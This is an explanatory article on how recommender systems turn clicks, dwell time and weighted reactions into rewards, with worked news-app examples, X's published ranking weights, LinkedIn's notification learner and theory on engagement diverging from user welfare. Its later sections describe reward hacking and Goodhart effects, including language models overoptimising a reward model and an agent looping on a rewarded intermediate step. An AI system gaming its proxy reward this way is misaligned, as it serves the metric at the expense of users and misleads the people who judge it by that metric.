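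Kuaishou tested a refined version for 24 hours on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Watch time rose by 0.746%, which is large for an app where a typical improvement is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly, so there was no other sign that people liked the videos more, although one day is a short test.

Newer methods mostly improve predictions of watch time. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) predicts a whole distribution of watch times, because most views are short and a few are very long. It also describes an approach called counterfactual watch time, which estimates how long someone would have kept watching if the video hadn't ended. For example, someone who finishes a ten-second clip might have been happy to watch for a minute. According to the paper,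 a weakness of this approach is that it ignores replays, which are logged as watch times longer than the video.

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, leave Kuaishou's existing predictor unchanged and train a second model to correct it. They found that the predictor overestimates views that turn out short and underestimates those that turn out long, even among videos of similar length. Some of this error is unavoidable. If half of all viewers leave after 5 seconds and half stay for 55, and the two groups can't be distinguished in advance, the best single guess is 30. The second model estimates the predictable part of the error from signals such as how likely the user is predicted to react in other ways, and multiplies the original prediction by a correction factor.

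This cut the average prediction error in production by 12.6%. In three live tests at different stages of Kuaishou's ranking system, time spent per device rose by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20%, and the company rolled out all three changes. As in 2022, the measure of success was time. Better forecasts of watch time give users more of whatever they watch for longest, which helps them only to the extent that watch time reflects what they value.

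### Counting only clicks that led to reading

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, changed the target itself. They work on the article feed of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and they argue that a good recommender should get people useful information efficiently, so more time isn't always better. Their system keeps the click as the basic signal but trains only on what they call valid reads. A click qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

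- The user stayed for more than 15 seconds.
- The user had clicked fewer than seven items in the past week, so that the system can't afford to ignore any of their few clicks.
- The stay was longer than the shortest 10% of past visits to the same item, which gives naturally short items a chance.

The system discards anything under 5 seconds regardless. It then gives each valid read a weight that depends on the dwell time $T$ in seconds:

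$$T_N = \frac{2.319}{1 + e^{-(T-15)/20}} - 0.744$$

The weight climbs fastest around 15 seconds and then flattens. It is 0.42 at 15 seconds, 1.35 at one minute and 1.57 at ten minutes. The tenth minute adds almost nothing, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about when visitors make up their minds.

In a seven-day test on nearly 5 million users, training on valid reads raised the click-through rate by 1.9%, and adding the weights increased the gain to 2.6%. Dwell time fell, as the team had expected, with short visits getting longer and very long ones getting shorter. The result is encouraging because clicks rose even though the system wasn't trained simply to maximize them, presumably because people learned that the feed was worth opening. But Xie and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they were better informed, so the claim that the feed became more useful still rests on engagement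 signals.

### When a long stay is a bad sign

All these corrections depend on more time being better, other things being equal, which is doubtful on difficult pages. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of clicks, dissatisfied visits to easy pages were mostly very short, but on difficult pages their most common length was over 50 seconds. People need that long to discover that a hard text doesn't answer their question. On pages about technical subjects such as knowledge management, the most common length was about 70 seconds.

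Dwell time is more misleading on screens that people use to get something else done. A user who spends four minutes on one page of a tax form may be working through it carefully, away looking for a document, or unable to find the right box. On a page of search results, a long stay can mean that none of the results looks right. In a menu, it nearly always means that the user is searching for a command.

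Suppose a team applied a video feed's dwell-time reward to a settings page. People would finish in 8 seconds when the privacy switch is at the top, but take 45 seconds when it is buried under three headings. The learner would receive more than five times the reward for the worse arrangement, and with enough data it would reliably find that arrangement. For such screens, it makes sense to penalize time instead of rewarding it.

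Short stays are ambiguous too. Suppose a user opens a weather page, sees that it will rain and leaves after four seconds. They got what they came for, but the visit counts as a failure under a 15- or 30-second threshold.

### The news app under different dwell rewards

In the news app, the options' scores depend heavily on the exact form of the reward. The scores below are per 100 showings and assume, for simplicity, that every click on an option produces that option's average dwell time (20 seconds for A, 40 for B and 150 for C).

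| Reward | A: teasing headline | B: useful article | C: autoplaying gallery | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total seconds | 200 | 240 | 600 | C |
| Clicks lasting at least 15 s | 10 | 6 | 4 | A |
| Clicks lasting at least 30 s | 0 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Clicks lasting at least 60 s | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Clicks with the WeChat weights | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | B |
| Seconds normalised by content type | 200 | 240 | 100 | B |
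| *Satisfied readers (not in the log)* | *2* | *4.8* | *1.2* | *B* |

Total dwell time again ranks C highest, because a gallery that advances by itself adds seconds whether or not anybody is enjoying it. Three of the other rewards rank B highest, though the WeChat weights do so only narrowly, and the threshold does so only if it is set between 20 and 40 seconds. At 15 seconds the clickbait ranks highest, and at 60 the gallery does.

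Real visits vary in length, so the switches would be less abrupt in a real app. Its owners would still have to choose the threshold, the curve or the content categories, and they can't determine which choice is right from the log of clicks and seconds. Xie and colleagues searched over settings for their curve and kept the one that performed best online, which is sound as long as the online measure is good.

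## How are several engagement signals combined into one reward?

In the news app, rewarding clicks favors the teasing headline, and rewarding total seconds favors the autoplaying gallery. Large platforms usually log many kinds of reaction to each item and combine them into one number, most often a weighted sum.

### Predict, weigh and add

For each item it could show, the software predicts the probability $p_k$ that this user will react in way $k$, such as liking the item, replying to it or reporting it. The platform gives each reaction a weight $w_k$, which is negative for unwelcome reactions such as hides and reports. The item's score is

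$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

and the items with the highest scores go to the top. If the system received $w_k$ points every time reaction $k$ happened, this score would be its average reward for showing the item. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing the reward.

Here are two invented posts, scored with four of the weights that the social network X published in August 2026:

| Reaction | Weight | Joke: probability | Joke: points | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points |
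|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.052** | | **0.081** |

The quarrel ranks first because people are likely to reply to it. By December, X had changed the weight on "not interested" to −55.72. With that one change, the joke scores 0.040 and the quarrel 0.018, so the joke now ranks first although the predictions are the same.

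In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". More accurate predictions don't correct poorly chosen weights. Stanford (2026) reports a study of X's feed in which the algorithm drifted further from what users care about as it got better at reading their behaviour.

### What X's published weights reward

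Twitter, now called X, released much of its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored them elsewhere and published them separately.

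Twitter soon replaced its first set of weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that the original weights, which the company called a legacy of its previous management, valued a like more than a retweet. The new weights valued a retweet twice as much as a like.

The table compares those 2023 weights, as given by Li and Gao and by the software vendor PostEverywhere, with the August 2026 weights that Antipov (2026) lists in the Russian trade-press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

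| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight for all three) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times the weight of a like. In 2026 the largest weight on an ordinary positive action was 20, for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere.

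X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react to a post in a given way, such as by liking or reporting it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would cancel a little under half of the like term. Many people instead divided the report penalty of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

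The treatment of dwell time has also changed. In 2023, Narayanan found no sign that the formula rewarded pausing over a post. He approved, because he thought such a reward promotes "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports two dwell terms. One, for whether the user dwells at all, has a weight of 0. The other adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing.

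If the prediction is in plain seconds, a post that people stare at without liking can gain a good deal from this term, despite its small weight. It would take 125 seconds to match a certain like, but likes are rarely certain, and five extra seconds add 0.02 points, as much as a 4% chance of a like.

According to one user's reading of the latest release (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), a like was worth 0.708 by early December. A click was worth 0.274, plus another 0.385 if the person stayed for at least ten seconds. The penalty for "not interested" had risen in four steps since August.

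X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such a post don't count towards its rank, though Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch needed for this was on. The label is a patch for a problem the weights helped to create, since rewarding replies gives authors a reason to provoke them.

These weights are unusually good evidence of what a platform rewards, though outsiders can't check that the published code is the code that runs. Bekavac and Mayer (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026) traced X's 2025 release back from the finished feed and found 13 places where the live system depended on something missing from the release. For some components, they could see what the code did but not how strong its effect was, because its values were set elsewhere.

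### Facebook and the angry reaction

Facebook rebuilt its feed in 2018 around what it called "meaningful social interactions", favouring posts that people respond to over posts they only look at. But people respond for many reasons, including anger. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, Facebook's researchers found that its ranking algorithm was prioritising posts with emoji reactions, especially the angry face. The company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were "disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and fake news".

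A positive weight on the angry face rewards the system for showing more posts that annoy users. The data scientists' finding about which posts drew angry reactions makes that a poor choice of weight, but it doesn't show how much less misinformation users would have seen under a different formula.

### How teams choose the weights

Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how LinkedIn did it. Their software decides whether to send each candidate notification. Its reward after decision $t$ is

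$$r_t = w_{\text{visit}} \cdot \text{visits}_t + w_{\text{click}} \cdot \text{click}_t - w_{\text{send}} \cdot \text{sent}_t$$

where $\text{visits}_t$ is the number of times the user comes to the site before the next decision, and $\text{click}_t$ and $\text{sent}_t$ are 1 or 0. The last term is there because a learner rewarded only for visits and clicks would send far too much.

The team based its first guess at the weights on past experiments and analyses of how each metric relates to the company's long-term goals. It then trained several policies with different weights, compared them on logged data and tested the most promising ones on live users. As expected, raising the weight on visits produced policies that sent more notifications.

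Other teams search for weights more mechanically. *RL Techniques for Value Modeling in Search and Recommendation Ranking*, a set of technical notes, mentions grid search, which tries every combination from a list of candidate weights, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next combination. Both need a top-line metric, a single measure used to pick the best combination.

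Suppose the news app's owners fix the reward at 1 point per click and search for the best number of points per second. They try 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The first two values select A, the teasing headline, and the others select C, the autoplaying gallery. The owners will keep one of the first two values if they judge the results by clicks, and one of the others if they judge by reading time. Their choice of metric determines the outcome, so the search is not a neutral way to balance the two signals.

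The weights on engagement signals are often a fast substitute for a metric that is too slow or too noisy to use as a reward, such as retention, which measures whether and how soon users come back. The metric that teams must raise before they can launch new weights therefore helps show what the platform is optimising.

### Setting limits instead of weights

Some teams find it easier to cap the number of notifications they send than to decide how many clicks one notification is worth. They can use constrained optimisation, which maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits.

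Take a simplified version of LinkedIn's problem. For candidate notification $i$, let $v_i$ be the predicted number of extra visits from sending it and $c_i$ the predicted chance of a click. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the app sends it and 0 otherwise. The team wants as many extra visits as possible, with at least $C$ clicks and at most $N$ notifications:

$$\max \sum_i x_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i c_i \ge C, \quad \sum_i x_i \le N$$

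The standard method attaches a price to each limit, $\beta$ for clicks and $\lambda$ for sending, and moves both limits into the objective:

$$\sum_i x_i\,(v_i + \beta c_i - \lambda) \;-\; \beta C + \lambda N$$

The last two terms don't depend on what the app sends, so the app can judge each notification separately. It should send notification $i$ if $v_i + \beta c_i > \lambda$. LinkedIn's previous system used a rule of this form, with a more elaborate threshold in place of a single $\lambda$.

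The result is again a weighted sum, but the limits determine the weights. Software can find these weights by trial and error, raising $\beta$ when clicks fall short of $C$ and lowering it towards zero when they exceed it. A limit that doesn't bind has a weight of zero. The team must still judge which quantity to maximise and where to set the limits.

Limits are clearer than weights when someone can specify an acceptable level, but they don't always perform better. In a live test, Prabhakar and colleagues' weighted-reward learner sent 1.73% fewer notifications than the older threshold rule, yet visits rose by 0.24%, weekly active users by 0.18% and the notifications' click-through rate by 2.26%. LinkedIn then gave the new system to all users.

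The learning method mattered too. A learner trained only on logs tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in them. A version without a correction for this sent 7.72% more notifications than the old rule and had a 7.79% lower click-through rate. The corrected version sent fewer notifications and got more visits, which is a good sign, but users weren't asked whether the notifications were worth the interruption.

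### No weights on clicks and seconds select option B

For every 100 times the news app shows each article, article A gets 10 clicks and 200 seconds of dwell time, B, the useful article, gets 6 clicks and 240 seconds, and C gets 4 clicks and 600 seconds. If the reward is 1 point per click plus 0.01 points per second, A scores 12, C scores 10 and B scores 8.4. At 0.02 points per second, C scores 16 and A scores 14, while B is still last with 10.8. C overtakes A when the reward for dwell time rises above 0.015 points per second.

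No other choice of non-negative weights helps. Let a click earn $w_c$ points and a second earn $w_s$. For B to beat A,

$$6w_c + 240w_s > 10w_c + 200w_s \;\Longrightarrow\; w_s > 0.1\,w_c$$

For B to beat C,

$$6w_c + 240w_s > 4w_c + 600w_s \;\Longrightarrow\; w_s < \tfrac{1}{180}\,w_c$$

With 1 point per click, a second would have to be worth more than 0.1 points and less than about 0.0056, which is impossible. If clicks earn nothing, the second condition would require $w_s$ to be negative. (Penalising both clicks and seconds can put B first, but an empty slot would then score higher still.)

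The reason is that a mixture of A and C does better than B on what the app measures. Showing A on 90% of visits and C on the other 10% yields 9.4 clicks and 240 seconds of reading per 100 showings, which is 3.4 more clicks than B for the same reading time. The mixture satisfies only 1.9 readers per 100 showings, compared with 4.8 for B, but the log doesn't record satisfaction.

Setting a minimum works little better. Suppose the owners maximise clicks while requiring at least 240 seconds per 100 showings. Software that must choose one option picks B, because A falls short of the minimum and C gets fewer clicks. If it can alternate between options, it uses the mixture. If the owners raise the minimum to 250 seconds, software that must choose one option picks C.

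Changing the form of the reward can have a larger effect than changing the weights. For example, the 30-second threshold selected B because the resulting reward depends on how dwell time is spread across the clicks.

Li and Gao reach a similar conclusion about X. They simulated its 2023 algorithm, calibrated the simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure went to low-credibility posts, meaning those that linked to unreliable sources. Adjusting the weights barely reduced the advantage of these posts and sometimes increased it. Replies were 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts, compared with 46% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement, but in a weighted sum, enough predicted likes and retweets can always offset a lack of replies.

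The method that worked in the simulation was a gate that cuts a post's score unless the software predicts enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought. This is decent evidence that the additive form matters, but the gate is only a fix if that assumption holds. People also reply in anger, so the gate would not cut the score of a post that starts a quarrel.

Suppose instead that the news app could count satisfied readers, perhaps by surveying some of them. The reward still gives 1 point per click and 0.01 per second, and now adds $w$ points per satisfied reader. The scores become $12 + 2w$ for A, $8.4 + 4.8w$ for B and $10 + 1.2w$ for C. B scores higher than C when $w$ is above about 0.44, and higher than A when $w$ is above about 1.29.

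B wins because the reward now includes information that no reweighting of clicks and seconds could have supplied. The new signal still needs enough weight. If the owners tuned $w$ to get the most clicks, they would keep it below 1.29 and go on showing A.

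## Why can maximising engagement stop serving the user?

In the news app example, the click reward fails readers because the invented numbers don't give the useful article the most clicks. Several theoretical papers derive the conditions on users, content and rewards under which engagement and user utility diverge. Their assumptions differ a good deal, and most of the papers don't assume that the company is greedy.

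### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope that somebody takes the bowl away. A platform that treats behaviour as preference can misread its users in the same way, even if it is designed only to please them.

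Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive side reacts only to the item it has just seen. A reflective side looks ahead, and its gains and losses count as the user's utility. Items arrive one after another, and four numbers describe the situation:

- $p$, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.
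- $q$, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective side still has something to gain from another.
- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- $W$ is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.

At first the reflective side is gaining. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each is worth $\bar v - W$ after subtracting the value of the time. Then the reflective side has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs the user $W$. Expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are therefore

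$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Here are two invented feeds with $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$. They differ only in moreishness.

| | $p$ | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
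| Sticky feed | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The sticky feed's sessions are 71% longer but worth about a fifth as much to the user. A platform that ran an A/B test on session length would choose it. If the platform can change only $p$, it will keep raising $p$ to about 0.83, where sessions last 10 items and the user's utility is zero. Slightly above that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, maximum engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. The platform sees engagement climb steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

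Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$. Utility then rises from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, before falling to zero near $p = 0.9$. Session length rises from 5 items to almost 14 over the same range, so it's a good guide to utility only while utility is also rising.

### When engagement and utility agree

Maximising engagement can also lower utility when nobody is impulsive. With $p = 0$ and $W = 1$, people watch 2 excellent repair videos ($q = 0.5$, $\bar v = 6$) for a utility of 10, or 10 parts of a long-winded series ($q = 0.9$, $\bar v = 1.5$) for a utility of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, maximising engagement lowers the user's utility only if the chosen content is more moreish than the best content, or has a longer span and less value per item.

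That gives conditions for agreement: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value per item. If $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and $\bar v$ is always within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, then

$$\text{utility lost} \le 2\beta\, T^{*} + \frac{\alpha (v_0 + \beta)}{1 - \alpha}$$

where $T^{*}$ is the session length at the user's best feed. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and $T^{*} = 5$, maximising engagement costs the user at most 0.6, out of a utility of about 5. A general video app, which mixes lectures with pranks, is unlikely to satisfy either condition.

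The model treats the view of the user's reflective side as the user's real interest, which some people would dispute. It also assumes that users can judge what a visit is worth on average and that their tastes stay fixed. Field experiments are needed to measure how often people lose control of their viewing.

### How patient must a user be to steer the algorithm?

Users can counter an engagement-maximising system by skipping items they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. In the paper's model, a tempting item $a$ holds everyone's attention for longer than item $b$, but some users get more out of $b$. Each user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive side decides how long to stay.

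Suppose $a$ holds people for ten minutes and $b$ for four. A user who prefers $b$ has to open $a$ less than 40% of the time, or $a$ still earns the platform more. Each refusal costs the user whatever $a$ would have given them. When enough other people like $a$ for the platform to recommend it by default, refusing pays only if the user looks far enough ahead:

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

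Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the user's rewards from the two items, and the horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a user with discount factor $\gamma$. With rewards of 8 and 10, the user must look more than five recommendations ahead. With rewards of 9 and 10, the user must look more than ten ahead. Less patient users keep opening $a$, and their loss grows with every visit.

A button that lets users signal disinterest for a small loss of reward makes this easier. In the example with rewards of 8 and 10, a button that takes 0.2 from the user's reward per press cuts the required horizon from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm fully understands their strategies. Real users have less information, so their burden is probably heavier.

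### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem without assuming any inner conflict. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the software can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because screen space and attention are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is extremely hard. The table adds a starting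 point and a floor of zero for each attribute.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the rewarded attributes start out too low. It then reduces the unrewarded ones further and further, until everyone is worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum.

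They also show that utility falls below any given level when two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The more someone has of the rewarded attributes, the less another unit is worth compared with what it displaces.

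An interface rarely meets the second condition, because the variety in a feed can't fall below zero and a user can close the app. The result about minimums is therefore more useful to a designer than the one about unlimited loss. The result about minimums depends on the attributes competing with each other. A reward that omits accessibility does no harm if the most clicked layouts are also the most accessible.

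### Popular items for people with unusual tastes

In the model of Besbes and colleagues, engagement doesn't measure how much users like what they pick. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the platform doesn't know at first which kind a given user is. On each visit, the user takes the best item on offer or leaves with nothing.

A fan of silent films might accept a popular comedy on 90 evenings out of 100, for want of anything better, and get 1 point of enjoyment each time. They would also watch a silent film on 90 evenings out of 100, but get 5 points each time. Engagement is 90 in both cases, while total enjoyment is 90 for the comedies and 450 for the silent films. A platform that maximises engagement has no reason to find out that the fan prefers silent films. In Besbes and colleagues' model, such a platform never explores, even though the model includes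 no impulsive users or clickbait.

One remedy is to show a mixture of popular and niche items early on. A user who picks a niche item over a popular one reveals a preference that a page of popular items would have hidden. The further ahead the platform looks, the closer this policy comes to maximising both utility and engagement. This result comes from a model built around a hidden minority, so it doesn't show how much users of a real platform would gain. The small loss of engagement also depends on having several slots, because in an app with a single slot, showing a niche item leaves no room for a popular one.

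### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

A designer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state what that would require. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

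$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, raising the proxy reward can never hurt the user.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the software may use any policy, including policies that choose between actions at random, a proxy passes this test only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

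Suppose the news app had a much better proxy than clicks, one that scores the useful article B at 5, the teasing headline A at 4 and the gallery C at 1. That is the right order, since B satisfies 4.8 readers per 100 showings, A satisfies 2 and C satisfies 1.2. But always showing A earns an average score of 4, while tossing a coin between B and C earns only 3, even though the coin toss satisfies 3 readers per 100 showings and A satisfies 2. Because the average reward changes linearly with the mix of items shown, the designer can rule out every such reversal only by making the gaps between the proxy's scores proportional to the gaps in satisfaction, which more or less amounts to measuring satisfaction.

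The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness. Limiting the software to a finite list of policies can remove it. For example, the scores of 5, 4 and 1 are safe if the app must pick one option and stick to it. This is an argument for letting an interface choose among a few layouts that people have checked.

A learner that fully maximises the better proxy still shows B every time, which is what readers would want, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which counts a policy as reward hacking if it was trained on the proxy and earns less true reward than a baseline policy. In the news app, a baseline that picks options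 at random satisfies 2.7 readers per 100 showings. Training on clicks satisfies 2 and training on seconds satisfies 1.2, so both count as reward hacking.

### Noise, and errors that only strong optimisation finds

Clicks correlate with satisfaction across individual visits, but much less across the options the software chooses between. If the app picks options at random and readers who don't click count as unsatisfied, the correlation across visits is 0.62, largely because nobody can enjoy an article without opening it. Across the three options, the correlation between click rate and how many readers are satisfied is only 0.02.

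What matters most is the kind of error in the proxy. More data won't remove a lasting error, but such an error may still be fairly harmless. Write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m$$

If true reward and measurement noise have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. The items with the highest measured scores therefore tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but still better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this result to check whether independent noise is the only problem. If it were, true reward would always rise with the proxy. In the paper's experiments on language models, true reward rose and then fell, so some other error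 was at work.

Engagement may occasionally be an enormously wrong measure of value to the user, and such errors can make harder optimisation useless or even harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough limit on how selective a system can safely be when such errors occur. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal, the system can pick roughly the top half, but picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that chooses ten videos from a million is far more selective than either.

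The error in the measure may also depend on the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that raising the measure still raises the goal if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. But they construct another case, in which the largest errors occur at the lowest values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. Clickbait resembles this second case if the stories with the least substance get the most misleading headlines.

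Suppose one item in a thousand is a trap that scores higher on engagement than anything else but is worthless to the user. A feed that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random candidates has a 1% chance of showing a trap. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The traps hardly affect the average over the whole catalogue, so a team that used that average to check engagement as a proxy for user value would see little wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart and warns that weak optimisation may not reveal the problem.

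*The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports a similar result in teaching. Its metric for how well an AI tutor adapts to students came from established educational theory and passed the usual checks. Correcting the tutor to score better raised the metric at every decision point, but trained educators rated the new teaching lower in every category. The paper's explanation is that validation covers existing behaviour, while optimisation produces new behaviour on which nobody has checked the metric. It concludes that a checklist can certify a metric as a measure, but not as an objective to optimise.

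Even a small error in the reward can matter if the software can exploit it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then wait a very long time before it can reach it again. If the designer also gives a twentieth of that reward for a step on the way, the best policy is to stay on that step forever. A shopping app whose software is rewarded for purchases, and slightly for browsing, has some of the same incentive to keep people browsing.

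Engagement signals may also be biased towards quick, emotional reactions. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that these reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and easier to predict, so software trained on behaviour learns mostly about them. This is plausible, but Lerman bases the argument on earlier research and doesn't measure the size of the bias.

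### Won't unhappy users leave?

An obvious objection is that a platform that wastes people's time should lose them to competitors. The two-system model allows for this through $W$. Suppose the alternatives open to different users are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. The calm feed then keeps 94% of users and the sticky feed keeps 41%. Counting those who left, the average is 4.9 items per person on the calm feed and 3.7 on the sticky feed. A platform that counts total use would therefore choose the calm feed, even though the sticky one has longer sessions.

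But that depends on people having a better alternative. If nobody's alternative is worth more than 1.1, everybody stays and the sticky feed wins by 9 items to 5.25. Users' ability to leave also sets a low standard, since they stay as long as the app is slightly better than the alternative, which may be another sticky feed. The model also assumes that the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues note that content embedded on other sites bypasses that decision, and a well-timed notification presumably does too.

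### Isn't a little optimisation still good?

Maximising engagement often does serve the user at first. In the recommender with four attributes, total utility rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small enough increases in the reward also increase utility, provided that the reward covers the attributes people currently value most relative to the resources they require, and that the software doesn't waste resources. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that, with some care, reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time may have benefited users in this way.

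Designers can't tell from the reward alone when to stop maximising it. In that example it climbs from 2 to 14.1, with no visible change at 10, where total utility peaks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers keep revising the reward as the balance shifts, which here would mean adding diversity and well-being at about that point. To do that, designers would have to keep track of both omitted attributes, and well-being is the hardest of the four to measure.

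## What do field experiments show about engagement and what users want?

Theory explains how engagement and user utility can differ, but not how much they differ on real platforms. The cleanest test would randomly assign users to two versions of an interface, train each version on a different reward for several months, then ask users how well their version had served them. Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's software, so they use less direct methods. Some compare the platform's ranking with another ranking. Others hide certain posts or pay people to use an app less, then observe how users behave.

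### Twitter's ranking against its users' answers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranking rule that Twitter was using in February 2023. Its 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

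The table gives the difference between Twitter's selection and the newest-first list, in standard deviations. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.24 means that an item from Twitter's selection scores higher than one from the newest-first list about 57% of the time, and a difference of 0.06 means about 52%.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
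| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, but they liked its choices of political tweets less. The engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the site, according to Twitter's internal tests, but the gain in how much people wanted what they saw was barely detectable.

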